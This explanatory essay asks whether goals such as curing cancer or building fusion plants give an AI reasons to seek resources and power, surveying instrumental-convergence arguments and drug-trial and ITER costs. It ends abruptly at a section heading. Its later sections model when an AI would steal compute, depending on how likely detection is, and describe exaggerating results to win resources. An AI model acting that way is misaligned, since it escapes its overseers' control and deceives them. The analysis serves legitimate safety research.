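# Do ambitious scientific and engineering projects give an AI reasons to seek resources and influence?

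## Why might an AI told to cure a disease want power?

According to a long-running argument in AI safety, an AI with a harmless goal, such as curing a disease, may still have reasons to seek money, equipment and influence over people. Finding a cure takes laboratories, computing power and many people's help, and the AI might try to get these on a scale, or by means, that nobody intended. If so, a scientific task could pose the same danger as an openly strategic one, such as winning a war or cornering a market.

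The medical version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a superintelligent system told to cure cancer by discovering a process that removes cancerous cells from a person's body without harming the person. Although the task asks only for knowledge, its wording does not rule out stealing resources, multiplying robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses the same example to make the stronger claim that a highly capable system might actually try to build the laboratories or kidnap people. This claim needs its own argument, because a goal also fails to rule out countless actions that no agent would have any reason to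 take.

Part of that argument is mathematical. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. In the cancer case, the cure is among the k variables, but the state of the biosphere and the freedom of bystanders are not. If another laboratory would bring the cure even slightly nearer, nothing in the goal counts against building it.

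Pure mathematics gives a starker example because it needs no patients or chemicals. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the story from a standard AI textbook. The Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits Minsky only tentatively, describes an AI that converts all the matter in the solar system into computing material. A proof is a finite text, so the task ends once the AI finds one. The AI would still seek more computing because the search is difficult and nobody knows in advance how much will be enough.

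### Instrumental convergence

Both stories rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot, which he thought would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems, he explained that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to acquire more of both.

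Omohundro called tendencies such as seeking resources "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word's psychological connotations. He observed that most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the claim that an AI "wants" laboratories can be read as meaning that plans with more laboratories score higher by its goal, and that it picks the plan with the highest score.

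Bostrom's thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Popular retellings tend to omit his caveat that agents may often find acquiring resources not worth the effort if they have no easy way to get them, lack the technology to use them, or face competitors of similar ability.

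Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets a stricter test. A strategy is convergent only if the best available plan for most goals includes it, with "most" arbitrarily set at 90% of a large class of simply describable goals. A strategy does not qualify just because it is better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would too, and would leave money for other things. By this test, showing that a stolen laboratory would help an AI cure cancer does not establish that the AI has reason to steal one, because it might get the same laboratory by asking.

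Arbital also notes that a system can reason that more computing power would be useful only if it represents itself as a program that achieves more on better hardware. Training could make a system seek computing power without this reasoning, if programmers kept adding hardware, the system then did better, and the training reinforced whatever behaviour had led them to add it.

In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through money, equipment, computing, authority or influence over people. Researchers have tried to prove when capable agents would seek it, but their results depend heavily on what they assume about the agent's goals and surroundings.

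Scientific projects call for more than one kind of power. They use resources, which include money, materials, equipment, computing, data and labour, and they need influence to get permissions, funding decisions and cooperation from other people. A drug trial, for example, uses doses, scanners and nurses' time, and it also needs an ethics committee to approve the protocol and patients to volunteer. The kidnapping in Soares's example meets a need for influence, because it supplies subjects without the consent that a trial ordinarily has to win.

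In ordinary research, other people provide most of the resources a project needs. An AI that has been granted generous laboratory time may gain nothing by acquiring a laboratory of its own. But the people who granted the time can withdraw it, which gives a sufficiently far-sighted AI some reason to keep them content or to stop depending on them.

### Scientific tasks and strategic tasks

An AI that has to win a war or an election faces opponents who adapt. The power it needs depends on how much they have, and weakening them counts as progress. Nature does not plan against researchers. Tumours evolve resistance to drugs, but they cannot anticipate the next treatment, and the plasma in a fusion reactor does not respond to engineers' plans. A scientific problem therefore seems to require some fixed, if unknown, amount of knowledge and equipment, and an AI could in principle solve it without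 deceiving or outmanoeuvring anybody. This is why people hope that science would be a safer use for very capable systems than strategy.

An experiment at OpenAI gives this hope a little support. Researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek over tens of millions of games, in a space with walls, boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or seeking successfully. The hiders learned to block the entrances to a room with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps into the room and lock them there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith interpreted this as AI systems discovering that acquiring resources is useful. Crawford (2023), a sceptic about power-seeking AI, pointed out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them. On his reading, the hiders took the ramps because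 of pressure from their opponents. He granted that a more intelligent agent might think many steps ahead and take the ramps earlier, so the result is weak evidence for either side. Hide-and-seek is also a contest, so it cannot show what agents would do with a goal that nobody resists.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have reason to gather resources even if it had no competitors. People accumulate wealth partly for status and in rivalry with others, but spare resources are useful even without rivals. The system could use them to run faster and for longer, make backups, or work out better plans. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources from outside it, both to protect the region and to calculate how best to use it. This argument assumes that technology is mature and resources are very easy to acquire. It applies much more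 to a system that can send self-replicating probes to other stars than to one that runs experiments in a university laboratory.

For systems of the latter kind, the more pressing objection is that a scientific project involves many people who can resist the AI's plans, even though nature does not. Patients can decline to enrol, a regulator can reject the evidence, a funder can withdraw, and a rival team can hire away the specialists. All of them respond to what the AI does, which is the same feature that made strategic tasks look dangerous.

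In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would prefer plans that are more likely to achieve its goals. They conclude that it would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. A trial with a thousand volunteers involves at least a thousand such decisions, since each volunteer must choose whether to take part. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI whose project depends on many people's decisions has reason either to sway those people or to find a plan that doesn't need them.

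An AI trying to cure a disease would depend on other people, which some see as a reason for it to cooperate rather than seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who held that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent goals, useful to agents with many different aims, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. They reply that an agent of the kind they model cooperates only as long as it gains more by cooperating than by taking what it needs. Cooperation may remain the better option for a long time if the AI has no other reliable way to get hospitals, permits or patients' trust.

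### What the AI must obtain and how hard it must search

The cancer and Riemann examples illustrate different dangers, and the word "resources" tends to obscure the difference. One danger comes from what an AI must obtain to carry out a project, such as laboratories, permits and volunteers. The other comes from how powerful a search it must run to find the answer. A project can involve one without much of the other. Building a hospital of a familiar design takes a lot of steel and many approvals but very little discovery, while proving the Riemann hypothesis takes a powerful search and no approvals. A cure for cancer probably needs a lot of both.

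Some critics deny that a search for a solution could lead an AI to acquire resources. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post on a blog at Utrecht University, contends that an optimisation algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers define. A program that can only output steps of a proof, for example, cannot seize a data centre. This argument fits a chess engine, but it fits less well a system that can run code, place orders and write to people, because its actions already include ways of obtaining things.

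A search can also find solutions outside the space its designers had in mind. Soares cites Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. On physical hardware, the algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility the experimenters had never considered. The algorithm used resources that nobody had listed as available, though it was not seeking them in any interesting sense.

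How far a system searches depends on its rule for stopping. A maximiser always prefers a higher chance or amount of success, however small the gain. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and whether each one met the specification, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, unless another action would raise its chance of success more. A satisficer stops once the chance or amount of success reaches a set threshold. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Soares mentions a version of this idea, called "limited optimization", as a promising line of research.

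Crawford thinks that an innocuous goal could become dangerous only under extreme pressure to maximise, and that nobody has a commercial reason to apply that pressure, since endlessly checking paperclips is a terrible investment. This argument is persuasive for paperclips, but less so for a disease that researchers have failed to cure for decades, because the people in charge may well want the most intensive search they can fund.

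The proposed solution is to give the AI a design-only task, which ends when it hands over a design, proof or plan, and to leave all building, testing and negotiation to people. The AI would then serve as an oracle or tool AI, which answers questions or produces outputs on request but does not itself act in the world. People would run the laboratories and apply for the permits, and they could reject a design they disliked.

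Taylor (2016) describes a similar task, in which researchers ask a machine-learning system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. They might approve of a plan to rent computing power and search broadly through possible remedies, but disapprove of one to multiply robotic laboratories that experiment quickly and damage the biosphere. The system only proposes plans, so people would have to accept a plan before it could do harm. Whether this is enough protection is disputed, chiefly because the system might use consequentialist planning, which means choosing outputs by their predicted results. It might then favour a plan partly for its effect on the readers. Leaving people to carry out the plan also doesn't remove any reason the system has to seek resources for the search itself, as with Minsky's AI, which was only asked for a proof.

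## What does it take to bring a new medicine or a fusion plant into use?

If an AI only designs a drug or a power plant, people must still do everything that comes after the design, which is most of the work in both fields. Human trials and the official review that follows them take up roughly three-quarters of a new medicine's development time and more than half of its cost. The largest fusion project settled its main design in 2001 and is not expected to burn its intended fuel until 2039.

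### A new medicine, stage by stage

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein that a tumour needs in order to grow. Chemists and biologists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until they have a candidate drug. They need laboratories, collections of compounds and computing power, but few permissions. Tests in cells and animals come next, and require animal facilities, an ethics review and a supply of the drug that is consistent from batch to batch.

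Trials in people involve many more institutions. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Every trial needs hospitals, doctors, nurses and statisticians, as well as an ethics committee's approval. In the United States, the company must also send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can block a trial and later decides whether the company may sell the drug.

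*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates what each stage took between 2000 and 2018, mainly from trial contracts and FDA records. The costs below are in 2018 dollars and cover a single drug that succeeds.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Patients per trial | Cost | Chance of moving on | Who must agree |
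|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | None | $11.8 million | 68% | Animal-research committees |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | $7.1 million | 60% | FDA, ethics committees, volunteers |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | $21.0 million | 36% | FDA, ethics committees, patients |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | $89.3 million | 66% | FDA, ethics committees, patients, many hospitals |
| FDA review | 16 | None | $2.6 million | 88% | FDA |

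Companies usually run more than one trial in a phase. Dividing each phase's cost by its cost per patient suggests that a successful drug needs about 2,100 trial patients before approval. Phase 4 trials, which follow approval, bring the total cost to $172.7 million.

Of the candidates that enter laboratory and animal tests, 8.5% reach the market. For cancer drugs, the figure is 4.1%. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* (2025) gives lower odds, under 10% for drugs entering trials and under 1% for projects in preclinical research. The 1% figure probably starts from an earlier point, before researchers have a molecule good enough for formal testing.

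Manufacturing begins long before approval because the trials require doses. By the time the FDA reviews the drug, the company must show that it can make it reliably on a large scale, and inspectors may visit the plant. The stages in Sertkaya and colleagues' model don't include building a factory, so a drug that needs a new one would cost more than the model's total.

### Why estimates of the cost differ

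Published estimates of the cost of developing one new medicine range from $944 million to $2,826 million in 2019 prices (Simoens and Huys, 2021, *R&D Costs of New Medicines*). The best-known high estimate comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, who surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly selected drugs. They put average spending at $1,395 million for each approved drug, including spending on compounds that the companies abandoned. Adding the cost of capital raised this to $2,558 million, and adding research after approval raised it to $2,870 million, all in 2013 dollars.

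Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) found a much lower average of $1,336 million, with a median of $985 million. Their figures also include failures and the cost of capital. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests two reasons for the gap: large companies may run more expensive trials, and DiMasi and colleagues assumed that more drugs fail at each stage. The interest rate cannot explain the gap, because both teams used 10.5% a year.

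Neither sample represents the whole industry well. DiMasi and colleagues had confidential data from ten large companies, while Wouters and colleagues used public reports from 47 mostly small and medium-sized ones. The public reports covered only 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. Companies generally do not disclose what they spend on individual drugs, according to *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, a later study that used the same data.

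Including failures changes these estimates a lot. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cost of a successful cancer drug at $84.7 million, about half the average for all drugs. When they include the cost of failures, cancer drugs cost more than average, at $595.5 million against $515.8 million, because so few of them succeed.

The cost of capital is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up in the drug. The campaign group Public Citizen objects to counting it as a development cost. Its *Pharmaceutical Research Costs* points out that the cost of capital makes up $1.2 billion of DiMasi and colleagues' $2.6 billion estimate, and that nobody spends this money on research. The objection is fair if the question is how many laboratories and trials a drug needs. But a project that depends on investors, unlike one with a government grant, must still offer them a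 return.

A newer estimate, published in January 2025, covers 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* puts the median cost at $708 million and the mean at $1.31 billion, because a few very expensive drugs pull the mean up. The median direct cost was only $150 million, and failures again accounted for most of the difference between the two medians.

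For an AI trying to cure a disease, the most relevant figure is the amount spent per successful drug, including spending on drugs that fail but excluding the cost of capital. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate this at about $0.5 billion, and DiMasi and colleagues at $1.4 billion. Neither estimate includes the cost of the public research that identifies many drug targets. The US National Institutes of Health alone spent nearly $30 billion on research and related activities in 2013.

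The share of a drug's cost that comes after its design also depends on how the cost is calculated. Laboratory and animal tests account for 6.8% of the cost of a successful drug, which leaves 93% for later stages. Including failures lowers the later share to 73%, because about twelve candidates go through the early tests for every drug that reaches the market. Adding the cost of capital lowers it to 60%, because investors wait longest for a return on the earliest spending. These percentages are less certain than they look, since Sertkaya and colleagues took the ratio of early to late spending from DiMasi and colleagues instead of measuring it. The later share also excludes animal tests, although the molecule already exists by then.

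Most of the time is also spent after the laboratory and animal tests, with 86 of the 117 months (73%) from the start of those tests to approval coming after they end. A better molecule, perhaps one designed by an AI, might be less likely to fail, but it would still have to go through the trials.

### Money for fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The leading type of fusion machine is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which powerful magnets hold a plasma, or gas of charged particles, at about 150 million °C. The largest is ITER, which China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity, so the first power plant would still have to be built even if ITER met all its goals.

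ITER has no single official price. Europe covers about 45.5% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9.1% each, but 90% of the members' contributions are components and buildings rather than cash. ITER's *FAQs* explain that each member buys these in its own territory and currency, so a single converted total would mean little.

Successive estimates still give an idea of ITER's cost. The 2001 design was estimated at €5 billion to build. A later estimate for all seven members was about €13 billion, and a 2016 revision added €4 billion. The current schedule, from 2024, adds another €5 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The last three figures total roughly €22 billion, and those in the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* total just over $20 billion. The US Department of Energy's 2018 estimate was $65 billion,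 which ITER's director-general at the time rejected, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project*.

ITER's members have to keep agreeing on funding as the project goes on. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, reports that the ITER Council had signalled approval of the new schedule but had approved the spending profile only to the end of 2028, and the members' governments still had to agree. Members can also leave. The United States withdrew in the late 1990s and later rejoined, and the United Kingdom, which left as a result of Brexit, decided in 2023 not to return.

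Private companies depend on investors instead. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced in July that it had raised another $1 billion, bringing its total to $4 billion. The company calculates that this total is about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised. According to an industry survey of 56 companies, described in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, the industry raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years.

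Investors' demands change as a company grows. Venture capital paid for Commonwealth Fusion Systems' earlier funding rounds, but the latest relied on sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and industrial partners, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*. The company attributes the change to progress on SPARC, the demonstration tokamak it is building in Massachusetts. It had to build much of one machine before it could attract this kind of money for the next. The US government is also contributing $85 million for chips and power electronics in return for a stake in the company, as UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million in the US for fusion energy chips* reports.

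### Magnets, fuel and skilled people

ITER could not buy its magnets off the shelf because the industry needed to make them was too small. The strongest magnets use strands of niobium-tin, which becomes superconducting at very low temperatures. ITER needed several hundred tonnes of it, but world production had been about 15 tonnes a year. Nine suppliers expanded until together they could make 100 tonnes a year, and they delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. Barabaschi says the work took about 17 years from the first conductor to the last magnet and involved six of ITER's seven members. Some coils were too wide for public roads, so Europe built a factory for them at the site.

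Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses a newer superconducting tape, which allows smaller machines. In September 2026 it ordered 10,000 kilometres of tape from the Japanese company Fujikura for its planned ARC power plants, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026). The order is about twice what its SPARC machine contains, and Fujikura is expanding its factory to meet it. Commonwealth built its supply chain almost from scratch when it began SPARC. It now has more than 1,000 suppliers in over 30 countries and is asking many of those it used for SPARC to produce more.

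Fuel is a harder problem. The planned reactors burn deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Deuterium comes from ordinary water, but the only ready source of tritium is a type of fission reactor that makes small amounts as a by-product. According to ITER, the world's stock of this tritium is at most 20 kilograms, just enough for ITER's fifteen-year programme. A power plant would need about 70 kilograms a year for each gigawatt of thermal power.

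The first ARC plant should produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power. Based on ITER's figure, running it at full power for a year would take about 77 kilograms of tritium, nearly four times the world stock. No budget could buy that much, so a commercial plant has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. ITER will test ways to do this, but engineers have not yet shown that it works at the scale of a power plant.

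About 6,500 people work for ITER at its French site, and private fusion companies employ over 16,000 worldwide, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*. But much of the work depends on small groups with rare skills, so people are in shorter supply than these totals suggest. More than 150 specialists and at least 15 companies spent years making the last of Europe's five sections of ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that encloses the plasma, and the delivery of that section ended a 16-year effort, according to Teleborsa's *L'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di ITER* (2026).

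### Site, licence and grid connection

France modified roads, bridges and roundabouts so that about 250 convoys of exceptionally large or heavy components could travel from the Mediterranean to ITER's site by night. The site also needed a nuclear licence. ITER submitted its safety report in March 2010, and local residents gave their views at a public enquiry in the summer of 2011. The regulator's technical advisers produced a 300-page report with 800 questions. The prime minister signed the licence in November 2012.

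The regulator remained involved after ITER received its licence. Design changes and faulty components caused further delays between 2017 and 2022, when ITER was also discussing the permission it needed to assemble the tokamak. ITER now seeks approval in steps, with a more detailed safety case at each one. It will need separate authorisations to start nuclear operation and to begin using tritium.

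A commercial plant also needs customers and a connection to the electricity grid. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build the first ARC plant in Chesterfield County, Virginia, where local authorities had approved permits by August 2025, according to The Letter Two's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Lands $863 Million* (2025). The plant also needs a licence to handle radioactive material, under US rules lighter than those for fission reactors. ABC Money's *Hyundai Motor Commonwealth Fusion Investment* (2026) reports that the company has applied to connect to PJM, the largest US electricity market, and that Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half of the plant's output. The local utility, Dominion Energy, is helping to develop the site.

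Most of these agreements came before the company had a working machine. It published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics only in June 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). SPARC, the machine meant to confirm the approach, was about 80% complete in August 2026 (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company expects to switch SPARC on in 2027 and connect ARC to the grid in the early 2030s, but experts disagree about how soon fusion will be commercial. A fusion developer therefore has to persuade investors, customers and local officials while the design is still uncertain.

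ITER's timetable allows a rough comparison with medicine. Its engineers worked on the design from 1988 to 2001. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) schedules the start of research for 2034, full magnetic energy for 2036 and operation with deuterium and tritium for 2039. On that schedule, 38 of the 51 years from 1988 to 2039, or about 75%, come after the 2001 design.

Assembly of the ITER tokamak has recently gone faster than planned. Workers installed the sixth of its nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

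The 75% figure assumes that ITER's design was finished in 2001, but it has kept changing. A review in 2008 added new magnet coils. The 2024 plan replaced beryllium with tungsten on the wall that faces the plasma, and engineers are now designing, testing and manufacturing parts of that wall at the same time. Designers have to revise their work when factories run into problems or the regulator raises questions, so an AI that handed over a complete set of drawings would probably be asked to change them.

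### Dexamethasone and smallpox

Some projects don't require acquiring so many resources. In March 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford set up RECOVERY, a trial of possible COVID-19 treatments in British hospitals. One of the treatments was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used since the 1960s, so nobody had to design a molecule, test it in animals or build a factory. The first patient joined nine days after the researchers drafted their protocol.

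By June the trial's organisers had compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who received only the usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those taking the drug died within 28 days, against 41.4% of the others. The trial was cheap for its organisers, with an initial public grant of only £2.1 million, because the National Health Service already employed the nurses, treated the patients and kept the records. The organisers also benefited from other people's authority, as regulators approved the trial within days and the UK's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients. A newcomer with the same protocol and a much larger budget could not simply have bought this help.

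Eradicating smallpox took modest amounts of money and new science but a great deal of cooperation. A vaccine had existed since 1796. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign, which began in 1967, cost about $300 million at the prices of the time, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it. Adjusted for inflation, the total is roughly comparable to DiMasi and colleagues' figure for spending on one new drug.

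The smallpox campaign had to work in every country where the disease survived, because a single holdout could have reinfected its neighbours. Smallpox was endemic in about 30 countries in 1967, and Ethiopia did not start its programme until 1971. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the effort during the Cold War, and local health workers searched for cases from house to house. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If a government had refused to let vaccinators in, money would not have solved the problem, because no one else could have granted them access.

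### What the projects need, and who has it

Both projects create resource demand, the need for things such as money and equipment, and influence demand, the need for other people's permission and cooperation. A large budget meets much of the resource demand, with the exception of tritium and sometimes only after years of building factories, but it meets little of the influence demand. An AI with a billion dollars and a promising molecule would still need about 2,100 patients to volunteer and a regulator to accept the results.

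| Input | Size | Who holds it | Can money buy it? | Before or after the design is finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for a drug | About $0.5–1.4 billion per approved drug, including failures | Drug companies, investors, public funders | The holders must choose to provide it | Mostly after |
| Money for fusion | Roughly €22 billion for ITER; $4 billion raised so far by Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Governments, investors | The holders must choose to provide it | Both, but mostly after |
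| Laboratory and animal tests | $11.8 million and 31 months per candidate | Companies, universities, contractors | Yes | Before, and shortly after |
| Trial patients | About 2,100 per approved drug | The patients themselves | Only in part, because consent must be voluntary | After |
| Approval of a drug | Consent for every trial, then a 16-month review | Ethics committees, the FDA | No | After |
| Superconductors | Almost 700 tonnes of niobium-tin for ITER; 10,000 km of tape in one order for ARC | A few specialised manufacturers | Yes, but factories may take years to expand | Mostly after, with some orders before |
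| Tritium | At most 20 kg in stock; about 77 kg a year for one ARC plant at full power | Operators of heavy-water fission reactors | Only in small amounts | After |
| Skilled workers | About 6,500 people at ITER's site | Companies, laboratories, the workers themselves | Mostly, though some skills take years to build up | Both |
| Site and grid connection | Land, local permits, and a connection for 400 megawatts in ARC's case | Landowners, local authorities, grid operators | The land and equipment, but not the permits | Often before |
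| Nuclear licence | Nearly three years for ITER's first licence, then further approvals | Nuclear regulators, governments | No | After the main design, though it can force changes |
| Cooperation between states | 34 countries for ITER; every affected country for smallpox | Governments | Only in part | Both |

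## When does needing resources become a reason to seek power?

An AI's need for resources becomes a reason to seek power when trying to get more would serve its goals better than working with what people have given it. More resources nearly always raise a project's chance of success a little, because no cure or power plant is certain to work. Whether the AI has reason to seek them depends on how well people have funded the project, how likely they are to notice if it steals, and what else it cares about.

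### Using, asking and taking

Suppose a university gives an AI a month on its computing cluster to search for a cancer drug. The AI can use this time, ask for more, or take more without permission, for example by running its calculations under another group's account. If it uses only the time it was given, the university can withdraw access at any point. If it asks for another month, it may end up with more power, but the university still makes the decision, which the AI would be making itself if it took the month without permission.

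Asking for resources can amount to taking them when the request is misleading. An AI that exaggerates its early results to get more computing time has followed the procedure but kept the university from making an informed choice.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains such needs through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that certain conditions must be in place if some end is to come about. For a drug trial to happen, somebody must have doses and patients. But the trial does not require the AI to own the doses or choose the patients, so the AI would need another reason to control them, such as doubt that people will provide enough.

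### A model of theft

A simple model shows how the incentives fit together. The numbers are illustrative, and no real project follows this exact curve. Let x be the project's resources, with 1 equal to a normal budget, and let the chance of success be

p(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

The chance is 63% with a normal budget, 95% with three times as much and 99.3% with five times as much. Each extra unit of budget still raises the chance, but by less than the one before.

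A maximiser with no penalty on resources therefore always benefits from getting more. A satisficer that needs a 95% chance of success stops at about 3 units. Designers could instead penalise a maximiser by 0.01 per unit, equivalent to lowering its chance of success by one percentage point. It then stops at about 4.6 units, where the marginal benefit, e^(−x), has fallen to 0.01.

Now suppose the AI can steal resources and people end the project if they catch it. An AI that has a grant of g and steals 2 more units succeeds with probability (1 − d) × p(g + 2), where d is the chance of detection. If it stays honest, it succeeds with probability p(g). Stealing improves its chance of success if (1 − d) × p(g + 2) > p(g).

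| Grant | Chance of success with the grant | Chance after stealing 2 more undetected | Theft pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 92% | 57% |
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.3% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

Threatening to end a project deters theft least when the project is likely to fail anyway. With a grant of 3, the AI has a 95% chance of success and undetected theft would add about 4 percentage points, so theft improves its odds only if the chance of detection is below about 4%. With a grant of 1, the AI has a 63% chance and undetected theft would add 32 points, so the threshold rises to about 33%.

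Whether a grant is generous depends on how hard the problem is. If the problem were ten times harder, so that p(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10), a grant of 3 would give only a 26% chance of success, and stealing 2 more would improve the overall odds if the chance of being caught were below about 34%. People who fund research on an uncured disease cannot know in advance how hard the problem is.

Funding is also an expensive way to deter theft by an AI that hides well. If the chance of detection is 1%, people would have to grant the AI about 4.5 normal budgets before it would no longer expect to gain from stealing 2 more. Each further tenfold drop in the chance of detection adds another 2.3 budgets to the required grant.

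Better monitoring may be cheaper, particularly if it catches large thefts more often than small ones. When the chance of detection is the same for any amount, an AI that steals at all has reason to steal as much as it can. If each extra unit carried its own 1% risk of detection, the AI would stop at a total of about 4.6, the same total as with the charge of 0.01.

Letting the AI ask for more gives it less reason to steal. If people approve half of all requests and a refusal leaves the AI no worse off, asking is better than staying silent, and the detection thresholds halve, to about 17% for a grant of 1 and 2% for a grant of 3. But the AI could also ask first and steal if people refused, and the original thresholds would then apply unless the request had made people more watchful.

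The model leaves out everything else the AI might care about, such as honesty, other people's projects and its own future work, any of which could make theft less attractive. It also leaves out influence, which the AI may need for things a stolen budget cannot supply, such as a patient's consent.

### An agent that is indifferent to its surroundings

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove that capable agents take resources from places they don't care about. They model a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent spends resources in the regions and may get resources back. It chooses the plan that leads to the best final state, which it scores by adding up the values of the regions. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score.

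Their main theorem concerns plans that take resources from such a region and return at least as many resources as they use, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as it took to make. If those resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from the region. The proof is that leaving the region alone would gain the agent nothing, because it is indifferent to what happens there, and would deprive it of something useful elsewhere.

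They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent scores points for each bit set to 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, which scrambles that bit permanently, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit somewhere else. The agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to if the other regions contain enough zeros.

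Some critics have suggested that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space holds far more energy than the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that it would have reason to take the Earth's energy as well. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so a critic would have to show that this energy isn't worth the resources needed to collect it.

Another of their theorems shows that an agent that cares somewhat about the region still takes resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region. In the resource model, suppose the AI values leaving a group of patients alone as much as an extra 5 percentage points of success. With a grant of 3, extra resources can add slightly less than 5 points, so the AI leaves the patients alone. With a grant of 1, they can add up to 37 points, which may be enough to outweigh its concern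 for the patients.

Whether the main theorem applies to the goal of producing a single cure depends on whether the agent might fail. Suppose the score is 1 if a cure exists and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain to produce the cure with its own resources, no plan can do better, so the theorem does not apply. A weaker theorem still applies, under which at least one of the best plans takes more resources, provided that taking them doesn't interfere with producing the cure. The agent would then have no reason to prefer taking them or leaving them.

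The original model contains no chance events. If success depends on chance, as in the resource model, every extra unit of resources raises the expected score, so the agent has reason to take it. Researchers can rarely be certain of a cure, so the theorem's logic extends to most medical projects that a maximiser might run.

The proofs also assume that the agent finds the best plan, however much calculation that takes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is unsuitable for working out when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The model can account for other people only if the agent can predict their responses, which is a strong assumption for a trial with a thousand volunteers.

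### What an ideal agent would do under most goals

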